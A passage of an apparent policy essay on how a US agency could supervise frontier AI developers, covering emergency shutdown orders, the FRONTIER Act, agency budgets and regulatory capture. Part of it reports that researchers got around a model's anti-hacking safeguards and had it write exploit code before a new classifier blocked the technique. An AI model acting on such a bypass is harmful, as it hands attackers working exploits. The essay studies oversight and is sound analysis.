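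Suppose the Secretary served the order on March 1. It would take effect immediately and would have to include a preliminary basis, a description of the restrictions, and the conditions for ending them. Congress would receive a copy within three days. Larkfield would have until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Larkfield could see the information behind the order, and the government would have to show adequate evidence for it, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

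The provisional order would lapse by April 15, after 45 days. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with a written finding and the facts behind it. A final order issued on April 12 would last 90 days, until July 11. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding based on the current facts. Larkfield could apply at any point to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

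Larkfield could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court could overturn it if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The restrictions would stay in force during the case unless the court ruled otherwise. If Larkfield defied the order, it could owe $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defied it could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Larkfield could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

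Developers would have the least protection at the provisional stage. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary shut Larkfield's model down for 44 days and then dropped the matter, no judge would consider whether the evidence had justified the shutdown. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but six weeks offline could do a developer lasting damage.

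### Other designs

ARI's emergency order would also take effect at once, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could order particular safeguards or recall a released model. ARI expects such orders to be rare, because each developer would already have to state in its framework when it will stop development or deployment.

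The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their AI systems after an incident. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a serious gap in the bill, which covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

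Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. The threshold was 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only the Commerce Department could act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that technology companies were dictating an acceptable number of deaths. That criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act and the state laws, which use nearly the same numbers.

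Requiring the agency to get a court's permission before it issues an order gives the best protection against politically motivated orders. This can be quick, because US judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But the judge would have to assess difficult technical evidence in that time, and a cautious judge might refuse. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models.

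States may also acquire emergency powers. On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations, not yet law, that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to build verified ways to carry it out, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't list shutdown orders among the state measures it would bar, so California might be able to keep such a power if it adopts one.

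### The nineteen-day shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the government directed the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

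The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

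On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, which carried a New York Times report.

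The order did lead to a stronger safeguard. But Anthropic had to negotiate without a published standard, a deadline or a hearing, and its customers lost the models without warning. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that reviews of frontier models should have published criteria and a time limit, with written reasons for every decision and a right of appeal to another authority. If the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. That default would keep officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it could let a dangerous model be released because an understaffed office had fallen behind.

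Under ARI's rules, the government would have had to go to court by Monday evening, June 15. The FRONTIER Act would have made the shutdown easier to understand by giving Anthropic a preliminary explanation and a list of conditions for lifting the order. It would not necessarily have made the shutdown shorter, because a provisional order could have lasted until July 27. The government dropped its restrictions within 18 days, so under the act no final order would have been needed and no court would have reviewed the evidence.

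The FRONTIER Act also might not have stopped officials from using export controls. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could claim to be acting on some other national security ground. A letter as vague as the one Anthropic received would make that claim hard to disprove.

### Mistaken orders and late ones

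Anthropic had reason to worry about politics. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company had sued. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* described Amodei as a target of the administration. Nothing public shows that politics caused the June order. But without written reasons, nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was political, mistaken or justified.

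Officials can also act too late. An emergency power would not have prevented the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches, because officials would not have known to use it. For the same reason, waiting for proof of an *imminent* catastrophe is risky. If someone had already stolen Larkfield's weights, an order to Larkfield could not stop the thief from running the model.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how an agency might balance these risks. Suppose that shutting down Larkfield's model costs the company and its customers $40 million a day, and that the catastrophe in question would cost $100 billion. The order is worth its cost if the chance that it prevents the catastrophe is greater than

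*c* · *t* / *h*

where *c* is the daily cost, *t* is the number of days and *h* is the harm. A 3-day order needs a chance above 0.12%. A 45-day order needs 1.8%, or fifteen times as much.

Nobody could estimate such a chance precisely, but the comparison supports letting officials act quickly on limited evidence for a few days and requiring much better evidence after that. ARI's design does this better than the FRONTIER Act's, which allows 45 days on a preliminary determination. Congress could combine the two by keeping the act's requirement for written reasons and its ban on repeated orders, while requiring the government to go to court within 72 hours.

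Officials should also ask the developer what an order would do in practice. With a phone call before the June directive took effect, they could have learned that it would shut out every user. The FRONTIER Act's notice requirement would normally ensure such a conversation. When there is no time for formal notice, officials could usually still spare an hour to talk to the developer.

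## Can the agency stay competent and independent?

The agency could probably become competent if Congress funded it, because it would supervise only a few developers and could charge them for its costs. Keeping it independent would be harder. Companies could influence its staff through job offers and daily contact, and a president could dismiss its leaders or suppress its findings. Bank regulators have remedies for pressure from companies, though researchers have tested only some of them. Pressure from the White House has already weakened the government's testing centre.

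### What the work would cost

The Federal Reserve assigns a team of 15 to 20 people to each large bank. With teams that size, the agency would need 75 to 100 examiners for five frontier developers. At an assumed $400,000 a year each for pay, benefits and equipment, they would cost $30 million to $40 million a year. Some AI researchers earn several times $400,000 in industry, but an examiner who mostly reads records would cost less.

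The agency would also need secure computers and staff to test models, write rules and guard confidential data. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger federal testing centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. With the examiners added, the yearly total would be $97 million to $195 million.

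These sums are small for the industry. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so five of them would spend at least $16.7 billion a year. An agency budget of $100 million a year would equal 0.6% of that.

No existing office is close to this size. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, gets $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. At $400,000 each, 25 people would use up the regular $10 million, leaving nothing for computers. That is five people per developer, the same size as Larkfield's permanent team in the fictional year.

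Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and six to eight times its money, depending on whether one counts the loan, but it has no regulatory powers. New York's office had barely begun hiring by the autumn of 2026. The European Commission reported in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but those staff also promote AI research and coordinate policy, and the AI safety unit is only one of several.

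### Two bills and their budgets

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have put CAISI in charge of licensing private verifiers. The draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would have had to appropriate the money. CAISI could also have charged verifiers and large developers for its costs, and paid specialists up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. But the section creating CAISI would have expired after three years, which could have made it harder to recruit specialists, such as biologists, who had secure jobs elsewhere.

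The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, dropped nearly all of this. The U.S. House text creates the new office in one line of its definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce will appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. It authorises no funds and gives the office no special hiring or pay powers. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them. Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need the Senate's approval.

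The office would nonetheless have to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Suppose the Secretary appoints someone on day 30 and the first specialists start on day 130, since federal hiring usually takes roughly 100 days. If the public gets 60 days to comment and the office needs 30 more to revise, it would have to publish its draft rules by day 90, before any specialists had started. Borrowing staff from CAISI would help, but the bill doesn't mention CAISI.

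Congress could fix this with a budget and a later deadline, but so far it has been cautious about the money. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment to provide that much because nobody could yet know the right figure.

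Money alone won't fill the jobs. Wills argues that government can attract people who want to serve the public and make real decisions, even at lower pay. CAISI's record partly supports this. It recruited Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, but he left in 2026. In its job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, CAISI cites a "severe shortage of candidates" and warns that a new employee may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. Researchers with offers from developers might reasonably decline a job on those terms.

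### How companies capture a regulator

An examiner who hopes to work at Larkfield for three times the pay may hesitate to delay a release, in case its managers remember. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, offers some evidence of this problem. It found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the prospect of an industry job can also make officials tougher. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later took private-sector jobs had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps because it showed off their skill.

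Examiners can also be captured without hoping for a job at the company they supervise. Those who talk to Larkfield's staff every day may come to admire them and see risks as they do. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed the culture of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors deferred too much to banks. One supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

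Frontier AI is especially prone to both problems because the people who understand it best mostly come from a few companies. A recruit from Larkfield may have friends there and own shares worth far more than a government salary. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The agency may therefore have to keep such a recruit away from Larkfield, and perhaps from its rivals too, since a strict ruling against Osmer could raise the value of Larkfield shares.

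### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

In the full article on supervision, Wills lists eight remedies for capture: rotating supervisors at least every five years, moving their work off-site, making them wait several years before joining a company they oversaw, comparing companies more often, dividing supervision among overlapping agencies, having outsiders review the supervisors' work, hiring people with different outlooks, and appointing a devil's advocate.

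Peer review has some of the best evidence. For *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho ran a randomised trial with food inspectors in and around Seattle. Half of them spent four months making some visits in pairs, scoring the same kitchen separately and then discussing their differences. The pairs disagreed 60% of the time. When working alone, the inspectors who had made paired visits recorded 17% to 19% more violations than their colleagues. The inspectors were not known to be captured, but the trial shows that peer review can make inspections stricter and more consistent, which should also make favouritism harder to hide. An AI agency could have someone from Osmer's team join an examination at Larkfield every few months.

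Many state-chartered US banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, which creates a natural experiment in how overlapping agencies supervise the same firms. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The state agencies seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. A state that depends on taxes from an AI developer might have a similar reason to be lenient.

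Some of the evidence on rotation comes from a laboratory experiment. In Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), students played officials and companies in a bribery game, and bribes fell when the officials and companies kept changing partners. Real examiners have a harder job than refusing bribes, and they lose knowledge of the company when they rotate. Five years seems too long for AI, since the first safety frameworks appeared only in 2023. Replacing about a third of each team every year would be a sensible compromise.

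Cooling-off periods are common, but there is little direct evidence that they reduce capture. US law makes senior bank examiners wait one year before they join a bank they examined. A wait of several years would be a heavy burden on examiners in a field where knowledge goes out of date in months, and it could deter good recruits. The agency could pay examiners while they wait. If 20 of 100 examiners left each year, paying each $290,000 for a one-year wait would cost $5.8 million a year.

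Comparisons between companies would be useful anyway. If Larkfield's team reports two problems a year and the other teams report ten, a senior official should ask why. Nobody seems to have measured whether such comparisons, off-site work or varied hiring reduce capture. Researchers have studied devil's advocates more. In laboratory work published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who truly disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than someone assigned to disagree. The agency would therefore do better to hire a few people who really doubt the prevailing view, including some who think officials exaggerate the danger.

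### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can also fail by acting too slowly on what they know. Between 2019 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled from $71 billion to more than $211 billion. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

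Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published its review of the failure in April 2023. The review describes several delays:

- In 2021, examiners found serious weaknesses in the bank's planning for a cash shortage but still rated its liquidity satisfactory.
- They noted problems with how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022.
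- In the summer of 2022, they lowered its management rating and began preparing an agreement to make it correct the problems. The bank failed more than seven months later, before they had delivered it.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. They were also stretched, as the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The bank's growth had also moved it to a new supervisory team, which needed time to learn about it.

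Barr was judging his own institution and partly blamed policies from before he took the job. Randal Quarles, his predecessor, disputed that the policy changes had contributed to the failure. Whatever part those policies played, the examiners had found the weaknesses and had the power to act, but their procedures didn't require them to use it in time.

An AI agency could set a deadline for its own response as well as the company's. If Larkfield missed its August deadline for closing the gap in its monitoring, the case would go the next day to a senior official outside the examination team. That official would have a week to order a correction or explain in writing why none was needed. An inspector general could later read the explanation. This would work only if the agency could order corrections, a power the FRONTIER Act does not include.

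### Pressure from the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. The next director resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. The administration later renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

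In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

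Being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre had little of either in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models. It seems to have tested one of them beforehand, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. But officials who answer to the president's aides may find it hard to report a result that embarrasses a favoured company or clears a disfavoured one. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

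Congress can give an agency only limited protection from the president. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. But Congress could require the Senate to confirm the agency's head, fund the agency through fees, and make it publish redacted results on a fixed schedule. Congress could also require anyone who blocks a publication to explain why to Congress in writing. A determined president could still interfere, but the interference would be harder to hide.

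### Secrets, discretion and new duties

Companies speak more freely to examiners who keep what they learn confidential, but confidentiality also hides weak supervision. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not know how many problems the bank's supervisors had found. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress with anonymised information about safety incidents, but not a count of unresolved problems. The agency could publish how many problems each developer had failed to fix by the deadline, without describing them, and release fuller accounts once they were fixed.

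The agency's files would also be worth stealing. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had read its staff's emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. The hackers had had access for more than a year. Some large banks then limited what they sent the OCC electronically, which made supervision harder.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident and risk reports to officials who need them. A stronger precaution is to collect less. Examiners could leave detailed logs and model weights on the developer's machines and take away only their notes. The notes would still need protection, because a list of Larkfield's unmonitored machines would help a thief.

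Protections for companies' information can go too far. The Great American AI Act draft would bar any government from using information a developer shared with CAISI to regulate the activity that information describes. Taken literally, this means that if Larkfield told CAISI that its monitoring was off, officials could not use that disclosure to make Larkfield turn it on. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they also told CAISI to refer problems in audit reports for enforcement.

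Discretion lets examiners go easier on a company that is open with them, which Wills counts as an advantage. It also lets them demand something from Larkfield that they don't demand from Osmer. Written reasons and a right of appeal to someone outside the team would help, but a company may be afraid to appeal. Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor, found in 2015 that banks rarely appealed their examiners' decisions. So the agency should review some decisions without waiting for a complaint.

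An agency's duties also tend to grow. The Great American AI Act draft gave CAISI 27 of them from the start, including work on watermarks for AI-generated content and a list of occupations that need more training. Each may be worthwhile, but the same biologists and engineers cannot do them all. Wills would limit supervision to the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. Congress could do this by tying the agency's powers to the legal definition of catastrophic risk and requiring a new law, with new money, for anything else. The agency would then be slower to respond to a danger the definition missed, so Congress would have to revisit the definition every few years.

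### Where to put the agency

| | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **New agency** | Its own mission, leaders and pay rules | A slow start, and a single target for opponents |
| **Office inside a department** | Can borrow staff, buildings and lawyers | The department's other aims may come first |
| **Duties shared among regulators** | Several kinds of expertise, and harder for companies to capture | Gaps, duplicate requests and disputes over who decides |

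The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. The Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff in 2025, despite its separate status and its funding from the Federal Reserve. A new AI agency might take as long to start and be no safer from a hostile president.

An office inside a department could start sooner, but the choice of department matters. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with delaying a profitable model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split those jobs in 1974. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, but it also has agreements with AI companies to build computing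 systems. The version of H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep CAISI in Commerce, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which mostly develops measurements and voluntary standards. The institute is well suited to designing tests, but it is a less natural home for examiners who may have to order a company to stop.

Sharing the work among existing agencies would let specialists stay where they are, with nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and hacking experts at the National Security Agency. But developers might have to answer the same question three times, and each regulator might assume that another was watching the test environments. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some US lenders could even choose their regulator by changing their charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That office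 depended on fees from the companies it oversaw, and Congress later abolished it.

The most practical arrangement is probably an office inside Commerce with its own law, budget and Senate-confirmed head, plus a separate testing team at the Department of Energy that can report its results directly to Congress. The Commerce office alone would decide what a developer must do, so it would be clear who was responsible. If its examiners passed a model that the Energy team had found dangerous, Congress could hear about it from the Energy team and question the Commerce office.
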